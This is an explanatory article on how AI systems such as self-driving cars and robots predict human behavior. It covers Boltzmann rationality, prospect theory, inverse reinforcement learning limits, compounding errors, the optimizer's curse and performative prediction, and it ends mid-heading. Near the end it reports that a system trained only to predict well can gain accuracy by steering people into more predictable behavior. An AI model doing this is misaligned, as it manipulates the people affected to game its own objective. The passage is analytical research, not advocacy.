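# Human behavior models as a safety-critical part of AI planning

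## How does predicting what people will do differ from inferring what they want?

A human behavior model is the part of an AI system that predicts what people will do next. Self-driving cars use such models for pedestrians and other drivers, factory robots for the workers beside them, and small drones for anyone walking through the same room. A separate component, the planner, uses the prediction to choose the machine's actions. If the prediction is wrong, the planner can choose a harmful action even though its goal is sound.

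The related problem of making a machine's goals match what people want is usually called value alignment. It overlaps with predicting behavior, because one way to predict what people will do is to infer what they want. But a system can succeed at either one and still fail at the other.

### From sensing to planning

A machine that moves among people repeats one cycle, often several times a second. Sensors measure where people are and how they are moving. The behavior model turns those measurements into a forecast for the next few seconds. The planner compares the machine's possible actions against the forecast, picks one, and carries out only the first part of it before the cycle repeats.

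Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the cycle runs in the company's driverless taxis. One network fuses the input from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). A second network, trained from Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate onboard layer checks each path.

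The forecast is usually a set of probabilities. The behavior model estimates a policy for the person, written P(action | situation), which is the probability of each action given the situation. For a pedestrian at a curb, it might give 0.9 to waiting and 0.1 to stepping out. Applying the estimate again at each future moment produces a range of possible positions that widens over time.

Some systems also condition the prediction on the machine's own plan, written as P(action | situation, machine's plan). This matters when people react to the machine. A driver in the next lane may make room if a car starts to merge and hold speed if it does not, so a forecast that ignores the merge covers only one of these responses. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the two designs. Many systems predict first and plan second, which makes each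 part easier to build and test, but the car then treats other people's movements as fixed and can become overly cautious. Integrated designs forecast how other people will respond to each path the car might take.

Behavior models come in three broad families:

- Goal-based models assume that people pursue some aim, more or less sensibly, and predict the actions that would serve it.
- Models learned from data, most of them neural networks, find patterns in recorded behavior without assuming any aim.
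- Worst-case sets drop probabilities and mark out everywhere a person could physically get to in the time available.

Surveys classify prediction methods slightly differently. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) divides them into goal-based, pattern-based, and physics-based methods, the last of which use equations to project a person's current motion forward. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides them mainly into physics-based and learning-based methods.

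### One pedestrian, two questions

Suppose a pedestrian stands at the curb as a car approaches. The car's software correctly represents that she wants to cross the road unharmed, and its own goal gives great weight to her safety. But its behavior model assigns a very high probability to her waiting. She steps out, and the car hits her. The error was in the forecast of what she would do in the next two seconds, not in the account of what she wanted.

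In a planner's calculation, what people want determines the penalty for each outcome, and predictions of what they will do determine the probabilities. Suppose a crash has a penalty of 1,000 and waiting has a penalty of 1, and the car will hit the pedestrian if it goes and she steps out. The expected penalty for going is then 1,000 times the probability that she steps out, so going is better than waiting only if that probability is below 0.1%. If the model estimates 0.05%, the expected penalty appears to be 0.5, and the planner goes. If the true probability is 1%, the expected penalty is 10, ten times the penalty for waiting. Over 10,000 such crossings, the model would predict 5 crashes, but about 100 would occur.

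In this sum, the costs reflect what people want and the probability reflects what they will do, so better information about wants does not change the 0.05%. A designer could make this car wait by raising the cost of a crash to 10,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.01%. But the car would then also wait at every crossing where the chance really is 0.05% and the original costs favor going. This added caution can hide a bad forecast, but it makes the car less useful.

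Some planners set a fixed limit on risk instead of a penalty for it. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a small drone choose the most efficient path whose predicted chance of a collision with a walking person stayed under 1%. One of their cases shows how a planner can know what a person wants and still mispredict what she will do. The drone's software has the person's destination right and predicts that she will head straight for it. She instead walks around a coffee spill that the software has no record of, and a drone that keeps relying on the original forecast comes dangerously close to her.

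People also fall short of their own aims. Many drivers brake late, though hardly any want to. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of Human Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction and Automated Driving*, point out that a model in which the driver ahead never reacts late or brakes too hard could leave an automated car not defensive enough. Such a model may still accurately describe what drivers are trying to do.

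A correct prediction of what someone will do can also lead to a wrong inference about what they want. For example, a chess program may correctly predict that a beginner is about to lose the queen. Someone who inferred the beginner's goal from that prediction alone would conclude that the beginner wanted to lose it.

### Why behavior alone cannot reveal wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual name for methods that infer what people want from their behavior. They look for a reward function, a numerical score for actions and situations, that would explain people's choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no method can determine people's reward function from their behavior without further assumptions.

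"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a person as a reward function R and a decision procedure p that turns the reward into behavior. The procedure includes all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). The paper's first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some decision procedure produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose the procedure that produces π whatever the reward is. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

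Several different accounts of what a person wants can fit everything she has ever done. A pedestrian who always waits for a gap in traffic may want to stay alive and choose well. She may instead want to be run over but always choose the worst possible way to make that happen. She may want nothing and wait out of habit, or she may want only to do whatever she is doing at each moment.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest account of a person's behavior favors wrong accounts of what they want. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the account. An account that says only "she just does this" needs little more than a record of the behavior. A realistic account is longer because it must also state how strong each bias is and when it operates. An account that reverses both the person's wants and her competence is about as long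 as the realistic one, since it adds only two minus signs. The claim that realistic accounts must be long is a conjecture, and the measure depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. The basic theorem does not rely on that conjecture or on the choice of language.

If a machine tries to serve people by maximizing a reward function that merely fits their behavior, the data cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such a machine needs "normative assumptions", prior beliefs about what people plausibly want and how they go wrong. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes a practical workaround, which is to collect behavior on tasks where the goal is already known and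 learn from those examples how behavior relates to goals.

Prediction avoids these problems, at least in familiar situations. The proof assumes that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, so further watching would reveal nothing new. An observer could therefore predict everything a person will do and still know nothing about what they want. All the accounts of the pedestrian imply that she will wait, although they differ on everything else, and the car only needs to get that prediction right.

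### Why new situations bring the problem back

Predicting what people will do without inferring what they want works only if the model has their policy for the situation at hand. Recordings cover only some situations, so the model has to fill in the rest. Explaining a pedestrian's behavior as habit gives no basis for predicting what he will do at a kind of crossing he has never met. Reversing both his wants and his planning doesn't change the predictions, because the two reversals cancel in new places as well as old ones. The problem comes from explanations that are more alike but divide behavior differently between want and error. A driver who follows other cars too closely, for example, may accept the risk or may misjudge the distance. Both explanations give the same forecast on ordinary roads, so recordings made before his car had an accurate distance display can't be used to tell them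 apart. Once the display is installed, he will drop back if he was misjudging the distance, but not if he accepts the risk.

Economists have long faced this difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares models that summarize behavior with models that infer the preferences behind it. A model that summarizes behavior can predict the effect of a policy change if the records contain enough similar changes. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and seldom changed the tax much, so its records contain little evidence of how people would respond to a large cut. Researchers there estimated what car owners value, then computed what they would do under other tax rates. The forecast depends on the assumption that people choose rationally given their preferences, the kind of outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed is unavoidable.

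*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) puts exact limits on how well an observer can predict an AI agent's choices in new situations from its past behaviour. The argument also applies to any other decision maker that acts on an internal picture of cause and effect. In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and an observer has complete data on its results. The system then has to treat new patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two different internal pictures match all the earlier data exactly. In one, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The observer cannot tell which picture the system holds, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

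Forecasts do not always fail this completely. Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which an observer can rule out at least some decisions. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstance was already common in the old data. An observer who knows only that something has changed cannot rule out any decision. Their main results assume an agent that always picks the action it believes is best. People do this less reliably, so the limits on predicting them are unlikely to be looser.

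Knowing what a person wants is not enough to predict what they will do, because their behavior also depends on how they make decisions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver with limited attention passing cones and parked cars. A model that assumed full attention could not capture the driver's behavior, even when it was given the true reward and extra rewards were fitted to the data.

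### Does a model of wants help in practice?

Experiments can partly answer whether a behavior model should include what people want. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, January 2019; HRI means human-robot interaction) compared three ways for a simulated car to learn to drive near a person. The goal-based learner modeled the person as maximizing a weighted sum of five things, including progress, distance from other cars and staying in lane, and estimated the weights from examples. The black-box learner trained a neural network to predict the person's movements directly. The third learner had no model of the person and learned a driving policy by trial and error.

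The "person" was also a program, which in the main test maximized exactly the five things the goal-based learner assumed and had access to the robot car's plan. The robot car started behind the simulated person, with a strong reward for getting ahead, and did best by edging over until the person made room.

The goal-based learner earned the most reward from the least data when its assumptions were exactly right. A black-box model trained on prerecorded driving never learned to pass. One that kept collecting data from its own driving earned almost as much reward as the goal-based learner, but needed about a hundred times as much data. The learner without a model needed far more data than that and still fell short.

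Choudhury and colleagues then altered the simulated person in seven ways. The goal-based learner stayed ahead when the person had blind spots, and under a few other changes. When the person planned only one step ahead, the black-box learner overtook it after about 500 samples. The gap was widest when the simulated driver panicked and stopped whenever a car came close behind. The black-box car changed lanes and passed at full speed, while the goal-based car barely got around the obstacle. But when the researchers trained both kinds of model on the original person and tested them on the altered versions, the goal-based models performed better every time.

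Swamy, Schulz and colleagues later found a weakness in their test. Most of the wrong predictions had the person moving out of the robot's lane, so the robot still chose the correct plan. In a May 2020 revision, they replaced the task with one where the prediction mattered more. The robot now started in front, with trucks blocking its way, and had to merge ahead of a driver who would slow down for it. The goal-based learner managed this from the start. The black-box learner got stuck, even when it gathered its own data. Its model did not predict that the driver would yield, so the robot never tried to merge and never recorded a driver yielding. It improved only when the researchers supplied data from ideal driving.

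In this version, the black-box learner no longer overtook the goal-based one, even when the simulated person broke the assumptions. This was because of an error that happened to help the goal-based model, which wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver would slow down a good deal. The planner, which looked only a short way ahead, merged because of that prediction, and the merge turned out to be useful later. Swamy and colleagues warn that the same kind of error could do harm in other settings, and they still expect black-box models to do better on average once they have enough data. No real driver took part in either version, and the score was the robot's own reward, so a wrong forecast about the other driver could still count as a success.

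## What does it mean to model people as roughly rational, and where does the model fail?

To predict behavior from goals, a model needs a rule that connects what people want to what they do. The strictest rule is that people always take the best action, but a single mistake contradicts it. Robotics researchers commonly use a looser rule, the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely and no action is impossible. It needs little data and works in places where nobody has recorded behavior. It also makes strong assumptions, all of which people violate at times.

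### The formula and its assumptions

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option in proportion to its desirability. If tea is three times as desirable as coffee, they choose tea 75% of the time. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the robotics model to this rule. Making desirability an exponential function of value gives the Boltzmann formula:

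P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))

V(a) is the value of action a to the person, and the sum covers every action b open to them. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how closely they follow their goal.

Suppose a person chooses between two actions whose values differ by 1. At β = 0 the person picks at random, so the probability of choosing the better action is 50%. That probability rises to 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. As β grows without limit, the person approaches perfect rationality.

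β means nothing apart from the units of value. Counting in cents instead of dollars makes every value a hundred times larger, and β must then be a hundred times smaller to give the same predictions. A designer therefore can't simply carry a β from one task to another. When people act over many steps, V also has to include later consequences. Some versions of the model score whole routes, while others score each step by the best outcome that could follow it.

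Under this formula, the best action is always the most likely one. The odds between two actions depend only on the values of those two. The designer must know what the person wants, which actions are available and what they lead to, and the person must see the situation the same way. Once the goal is known, past actions don't help predict the next one.

### People treat risk in systematic ways

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) had people stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower never fell and earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stayed up, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that people will build the unstable tower 73% of the time, but participants built the stable one in 75% of trials.

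No choice of β fixes this because, as the Stanford AI Lab explains in its account of the work, the model can never make a worse action the most likely one. The closest it can get is β = 0, which makes all actions equally likely and uses nothing the designer knows about the person's goal.

Kwon and colleagues replaced the true values and probabilities with the ones people seem to perceive, then applied the same formula. They took the adjustments from cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A gain of R counts as R^α, with α between 0 and 1, so each extra point matters less than the one before. Losses shrink in a similar way, and a further factor λ makes them loom larger than gains when it exceeds 1. A probability p becomes

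w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is below 1, this inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. Losses have their own version of γ.

This adjustment can reverse a prediction. Suppose α is 0.5, so that people feel the square root of each gain, and the probabilities stay the same. The 105 points then feel like 10.2, and a one-in-five chance of them is worth about 2. The certain 20 points feel like 4.5. With β = 0.5, the model predicts a 77% chance that a person chooses the stable tower.

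In a separate study, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them $500, and stopping would make them late and incur a different fine. When the light turned red 95% of the time, stopping was the better choice. When it turned red only 5% of the time, accelerating was better, but most people still stopped. Both models fitted the first case about equally well, but only the prospect-theory model fitted the second.

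Kwon and colleagues scored the models by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities lie from the actual ones, so lower scores are better. Across the driving questions, the prospect-theory model scored −5.7 and the Boltzmann model −3.3. In an online version of the tower task with 50 people, the models scored −8.7 and −1.3 respectively. Part of the prospect-theory model's advantage was expected, because it has more adjustable parameters and because, in the online task, the researchers scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them.

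The laboratory test is better evidence, although only ten people took part. A robot using the Boltzmann model often reached for the cup its partner wanted and then had to plan again. When the robot used the prospect-theory model, the pairs finished sooner and the robot's arm traveled a shorter distance.

The Boltzmann model was more accurate when one option was clearly better, as in driving questions where people chose the better option 93% of the time. The people in these studies also erred toward caution, which mostly just slows a robot down. A driver who speeds through a light that is about to turn red is more dangerous, but the evidence for prospect theory in that case comes from simulated drivers. A car would also need to know the payoffs and probabilities the other driver faces, and it will seldom know how much that driver minds being late.

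### Similar options count too many times

Suppose three equally good routes lead around an obstacle, one on the left and two almost identical ones on the right. The Boltzmann model gives each route a probability of one third, so it predicts that people will go right two thirds of the time. But someone who sees only a choice between left and right would go right about half the time. Economists have known about this problem with Luce's rule, which the Boltzmann model follows, since at least 1960.

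Bobu and colleagues tested the Boltzmann model's predictions with 77 people online. When participants saw one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A second group of 37 saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right, and 15 of them (41%) chose the left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23%, or eight or nine people. The study was small, but the difference was statistically significant.

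Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction called LESS, which divides each route's weight by the number of routes near it, counting more similar routes more heavily. Similarity depends on features such as length or distance from an obstacle, and it falls off along a bell curve as those features diverge. Three identical routes then share the weight of one. LESS predicted that 47.5% would go left, and the data did not contradict this.

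The problem is worse for real movement because paths vary continuously, so every path has near-copies. A wide sidewalk offers many more similar paths than a gap between two parked cars. The Boltzmann model will therefore underestimate the chance that a pedestrian walks through the gap, even if the pedestrian finds it just as convenient. This error matters for safety because parked cars also hide the pedestrian from view.

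LESS requires knowing which features make routes seem alike to people. It also gave mixed results when 12 people guided a robot arm to show it how to carry a coffee mug. Engineers can't list every possible movement of an arm, so they compare each demonstration with a random sample of movements. LESS gave more consistent results across samples than the Boltzmann model in two of the three tasks when learning from one demonstration at a time, but the Boltzmann model was more consistent when Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 demonstrations.

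### Goals can be missing from the model, or change

In the route study, people also favored one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted because all three were equally long. Participants presumably cared about something the researchers had not included, such as distance from the obstacle. The drone that kept predicting a woman would walk through a coffee spill had the same problem to a greater degree. The Boltzmann model cannot distinguish an unlisted goal from a mistake, so it treats a sensible detour as irrational.

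People also change their minds partway through a task. A robot that assumes a fixed goal can be slow to notice, because it still counts the earlier actions as evidence for the old goal. Suppose a cook's first five actions are each three times as likely if she is making a smoothie as if she is making a parfait. The odds in favor of the smoothie are then 243 to 1. If she switches to the parfait and her next actions favor it just as strongly, the robot must see five of them before the odds are even again.

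*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that looks for changes in a person's goal. It keeps several subsets of the person's past actions and checks them against a bank of known ways to make each dish. If no subset fits any dish, the robot infers that the goal has changed and looks for past actions that could still serve a new one. It also does the generally useful steps itself, so that the steps left to the person reveal more about the goal.

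Ghose and colleagues tested the method on simulated cooks who switched between 30 recipes, with 870 possible pairs of first and second dish. It identified the new goal sooner than an earlier method that allowed for changing goals but relied on a short memory. Two methods that assumed fixed goals did worse than both. The new method still did better than the others when the simulated cooks made mistakes on 10% of their steps. In one demonstration with a physical robot, a researcher switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait, and the earlier method did not recognize the new goal until the last step.

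These conditions were easy in some respects, because the simulated cooks switched only once, took turns with the robot, and always wanted a dish on the robot's list. A pedestrian may have a goal the designers didn't think to list, such as going back for a dropped glove.

### People can misunderstand the world or miss a danger

People may also have exactly the goals the model assumes but be wrong about how to achieve them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A Boltzmann model that assumes players understand the game predicts errors scattered around a good flight, so it misses their tendency to crash short of the pad.

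*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to build in other biases, including the way people discount future rewards. Standard models shrink a reward by the same proportion for each additional period of delay, but behavioral studies suggest that people discount steeply at first and more gradually later. Researchers can add any one such bias to a model, but they have to know which biases matter in the task.

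A pedestrian looking at her phone may be acting sensibly on everything she has noticed. In *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2021) model a person as minimizing a penalty for being away from her destination plus c times a penalty for being near a machine. The number c is 1 if she sees the danger and will act on it, and 0 if she hasn't noticed the machine, is careless, or expects it to do all the avoiding. In their simulations, a car estimated c from a pedestrian's movements and could flash its high beams to see whether she responded.

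*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) tests the idea on a small wheeled robot. The robot's model gives people 25 possible velocities and treats half of their actions as deliberate and half as random. The velocity a person would deliberately choose therefore has a probability of 52%, and each of the others has 2%. If the robot observes a step that an inattentive person would choose and an attentive person would not, its estimate that the person is inattentive rises from 50% to 96%.

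The robot learned to distinguish a person who was avoiding it from one who was not. It had to deviate 62% more from its shortest path for the person who was not avoiding it, by Amiri and Hosseinzadeh's measure. The experiment did not measure how often such estimates are wrong. The update rule also doesn't account for changes in a person's attention, so the robot's estimate can lag behind those changes, just as a robot that assumes a fixed goal can be slow to recognize a new one. If three steps have suggested that someone is paying attention, it takes three steps of equally strong contrary evidence to cancel them.

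Amiri and Hosseinzadeh also found in simulation that when the modeled person did not anticipate the robot's movements, the forecast of her position spread out and the robot took a longer route.

### Why a persistent bias is worse than noise

Consistent errors add up over time instead of canceling out, as random ones tend to. Suppose a model gives a driver a 10% chance of failing to yield in any given second. If each second is independent, the chance that the driver fails to yield for five seconds in a row is 1 in 100,000. But if the 10% reflects one driver in ten who has not seen the other car and won't yield at all, that chance is 1 in 10. The two assumptions are equally accurate for any single second, but their predictions for the full five seconds differ by a factor of 10,000.

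*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows that the standard model assumes a person's choices are independent of each other, given their goal. In the paper's example, a commuter can take route A, B or C to work. B is the shortest, but she has taken A four days in a row. Because the model is already given her goal of getting to work, those four days don't change its prediction, and it still predicts B for the fifth.

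Some planners estimate β as they go, which would lower it after each unexpected action. That spreads the forecast over more routes without moving it toward the one the person actually takes. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary by situation, so a model can assign mistakes a higher probability in some situations than in others. But the best action is still the most likely one wherever β is above zero.

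Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single actions or routes. The probability that a person has policy π is proportional to exp(β × J(π)), where J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average. Higher-reward policies start out more likely, and each action the person takes then raises the probability of the policies that would have produced it.

In a simplified version of the commuter example, suppose 70% of people usually take B, 20% usually take A and 10% usually take C. Each person follows their habit on 90% of days and takes each of the other routes on 5%. Before any observation, the chance that a commuter takes A is 22%. After we observe the commuter taking A on one day, it rises to about 75%, and after four days on A it is about 90%. In a model that treats the days as independent, it would stay at 22%.

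Real tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a neural network to produce a wide variety of reasonably good ones, using a string of random numbers to select each policy. They tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens they tried, the standard Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model predicted them nearly as well as a model trained to imitate recorded players, and it adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

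The method was still given the game's exact reward, which a car would not have for a pedestrian. It also assumes that people are close to optimal. When Laidlaw and Dragan used it to train a cooking partner, the partner did better than one trained with the Boltzmann model, although the "human" in that test was a program that imitated people. Surprisingly, letting the partner remember the other player's actions made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory are harder to train.

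### What a wrong model does to inferred rewards

Researchers can also use the Boltzmann model to infer what a person wants, by finding the reward function that makes the person's behavior most likely. Errors in the model then become errors in the inferred reward. For example, if Lunar Lander players keep falling short of the pad because they misjudge gravity, a program that assumes they understand gravity may infer that they were aiming for a closer pad.

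Hong and colleagues proved that small errors in a model of human behavior can cause large errors in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of observations, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible value. But the construction is contrived, because it changes the person's action probabilities only around the exact actions that appear in the data.

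They also proved a more hopeful result under a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that someone who already prefers the train won't switch to the bus because the train gets better. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the model and the person, where the constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. Because the error is squared, halving the bound on the error itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

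Hong and colleagues then simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and smaller errors in the model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a program to imitate the ten real players and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal pilot. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the share of imitation rose. This is an easy test because mixing moves the model directly toward the players' actual behavior, whereas a real improvement might correct one bias and leave another in place. Each task also had only one unknown number to infer, so there were few ways for the inference to go wrong.

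In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors a model can tolerate, assuming unlimited data. The Boltzmann model leads to a reward with the correct best policies as long as people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. If the reward also has to rank all the other policies correctly, the only error the Boltzmann model can tolerate is a wrong β. A model that assumes perfect rationality can tolerate no error.

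The people who built stable towers don't meet even the looser of these conditions, because they chose the worse option most often. A program that assumed the Boltzmann model would infer that they valued the stable tower at more than its 20 points.

No standard model is robust to a wrong assumption about how actions affect the world or how much people discount the future. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, call the discounting result somewhat surprising, since researchers often choose the discount rate more or less arbitrarily. The proof requires the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward, so it leaves open whether a slightly wrong discount rate does only slight damage.

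In their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. They also object that Hong and colleagues measured error by the numerical distance between rewards, because rewards that are almost the same numerically can lead to opposite actions. For example, one reward function might give 0.01 for stopping and 0 for going, while another gives 0 for stopping and 0.01 for going. Skalse and Abate add that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues left open whether it usually holds. The hopeful result therefore applies to an unknown share of real cases.

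### How far this carries over to prediction

A wrong model of human behavior harms prediction less than it harms reward inference. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, the learning program finds a reward that, when put back through the same wrong model, reproduces the observed behavior. A program that places the landing pad too close can therefore still predict where the players will land.

The forecast can fail when the situation changes, as with the driver who gets a distance display. If the players learned to judge gravity properly, they would reach the real pad, but the program would still predict that they would end up at the false one. Skalse and Abate show that once the effects of actions or the discount rate change, none of the standard models can guarantee a reward whose best policies are the right ones, even if the model of behavior was correct in the original setting.

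When the goal is known rather than inferred, a small error in the model causes only a small error in the forecast. But a small average error can matter a great deal for planning. For the pedestrian at the curb, the model predicted a probability of 0.05% when the true probability was 1%, a KL divergence of only about 0.02. Predicting 50% when the true probability is 60% gives the same divergence, but only the first error makes the car go when it should wait.

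## How does a wrong prediction become an unsafe plan?

The example of the pedestrian at the curb involved one decision and one wrong probability. Most plans last several seconds and depend on a chain of predictions. The planner also chooses among many possible plans, and people nearby react to what the machine does. Each of these creates another way for an error in the behavior model to cause harm.

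### Small errors add up over a plan

Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any one event. If a model gives a pedestrian a 90% chance of waiting and a 10% chance of stepping out, and the true figures are 89% and 11%, the distance is 0.01.

Suppose the distance between the model and the person is at most ε at every step of a plan that lasts T steps. Imagine a simulated person who follows the model's probabilities alongside the real one, with their random choices matched as closely as possible. As long as the two have acted identically so far, the chance that they act differently at the next step is at most ε. The chance that they differ anywhere in the plan is therefore at most ε added up T times. If they never differ, either both collide with the car or neither does. The same holds for any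 other event, so:

|true probability − predicted probability| ≤ Tε

With ε = 0.01 and T = 20, a prediction can be off by up to 20 percentage points. If a planner certifies a plan at a 1% risk of collision, the bound guarantees only that the true risk is below 21%. Guaranteeing a true risk of no more than 2% would require an ε of 0.0005 or less.

The true risk can come close to this limit. Suppose the model predicts that a pedestrian will never step out, but she has a 1% chance of doing so at each time step. Over 20 time steps, the chance that she steps out at some point is 18%.

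Most errors do less damage, because they partly cancel each other out or concern actions that don't affect the plan. Frequent replanning also helps, because the planner can replace part of its forecast with what it has since observed, but only while the car can still change course. Once the car has pulled out across a lane of traffic, it depends on its prediction of the next few seconds.

The bound also requires the model's error to stay within ε given everything the person has already done. The earlier model gives every driver a 10% chance per second of failing to yield, when in fact one driver in ten never yields. After a driver has failed to yield once, the true chance that he fails again is 100%, so ε must be at least 0.9, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

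An average prediction error of ε is good enough if the average is taken over the situations that the plan will lead to. Test recordings may not include those situations, because they show how people responded to other plans.

### The planner favors plans that the model overrates

A planner may choose a dangerous plan if an error in the behavior model makes that plan look safe. When an error instead makes a good plan look dangerous, the planner usually drops it and loses some time. The chosen plan therefore tends to be worse than predicted, even when the model's errors average out to zero across all plans. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

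Suppose a car has ten ways to merge, each with a true collision risk of 2%. The model rates each one at either 1% or 3%, with equal chance, so its ratings are correct on average. The chance that at least one merge is rated 1% is 99.9%, so the planner almost always picks a merge whose true risk is twice its rating.

The curse does more harm when a safer option is available. Suppose waiting has a risk of 0.5%, which the model rates correctly, and 100 more aggressive plans each have a risk of 5%. The model has a 97% chance of rating each aggressive plan correctly and a 3% chance of rating its risk at only 0.1%. The planner will choose an aggressive plan if the model underrates even one of them, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. The planner therefore usually takes ten times the risk of waiting, even though the model rates nearly every plan correctly.

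If the planner considered only 10 aggressive plans, it would make this mistake 26% of the time. Considering more plans therefore makes the car more dangerous unless the model improves too. Real plans resemble each other, so their errors are seldom independent, and 100 plans may create far fewer than 100 separate chances of a mistake.

A planner can correct for the curse by treating a surprisingly good rating as partly luck. In this example, every plan with a rated risk of 0.1% actually has a risk of 5%, so a planner with data on the model's past accuracy would ignore those ratings. But a car has little data on how accurate the model is for maneuvers the car rarely tries.

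*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) describes three wrong predictions in simulated traffic. One car predicted that parked cars would turn, which didn't affect its driving. Another predicted that nearby cars would change lanes, which made it drive inefficiently. The third was behind a stopped truck and predicted that the truck would move. It started a lane change and collided.

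### Acting on a prediction can change what people do

People also react to the machine, so its actions change the behavior it predicts. Engineers call this a closed loop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

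Something similar could happen on a road. Suppose human drivers cut in front of each other at 10% of opportunities. A self-driving car trained on records of their driving leaves more room when it expects more cut-ins, and the extra room leads to more of them. Suppose the actual rate of cut-ins in front of the car is 10% plus half the predicted rate. The first model predicts 10%, but drivers cut in 15% of the time. After retraining, the model predicts 15% and the actual rate rises to 17.5%. With further retraining, both rates approach 20%.

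Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a model if behavior responds weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. In the cut-in example, if each extra percentage point in the prediction added more than one point to the actual rate, every new model would predict too few cut-ins until drivers cut in at every opportunity.

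*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for a broad class of methods that learn as data arrive, provided they do about as well, on average over time, as the best fixed model chosen in hindsight.

A stable model can still be a bad choice. The car in the example predicts cut-ins correctly, but it faces twice as many as human drivers do. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error of any, when each model is tested on the data it would produce.

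The stable model is also not always the most accurate. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In one example, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the prediction is 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The stable prediction is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a prediction of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher prediction makes heads more likely, so the tosses are easier to predict, and this outweighs the error in the prediction.

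A system trained only to predict well can therefore improve its accuracy by making people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) review, also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes learning, which fits a model to behavior, from steering, which changes the behavior.

### People may treat automated cars differently

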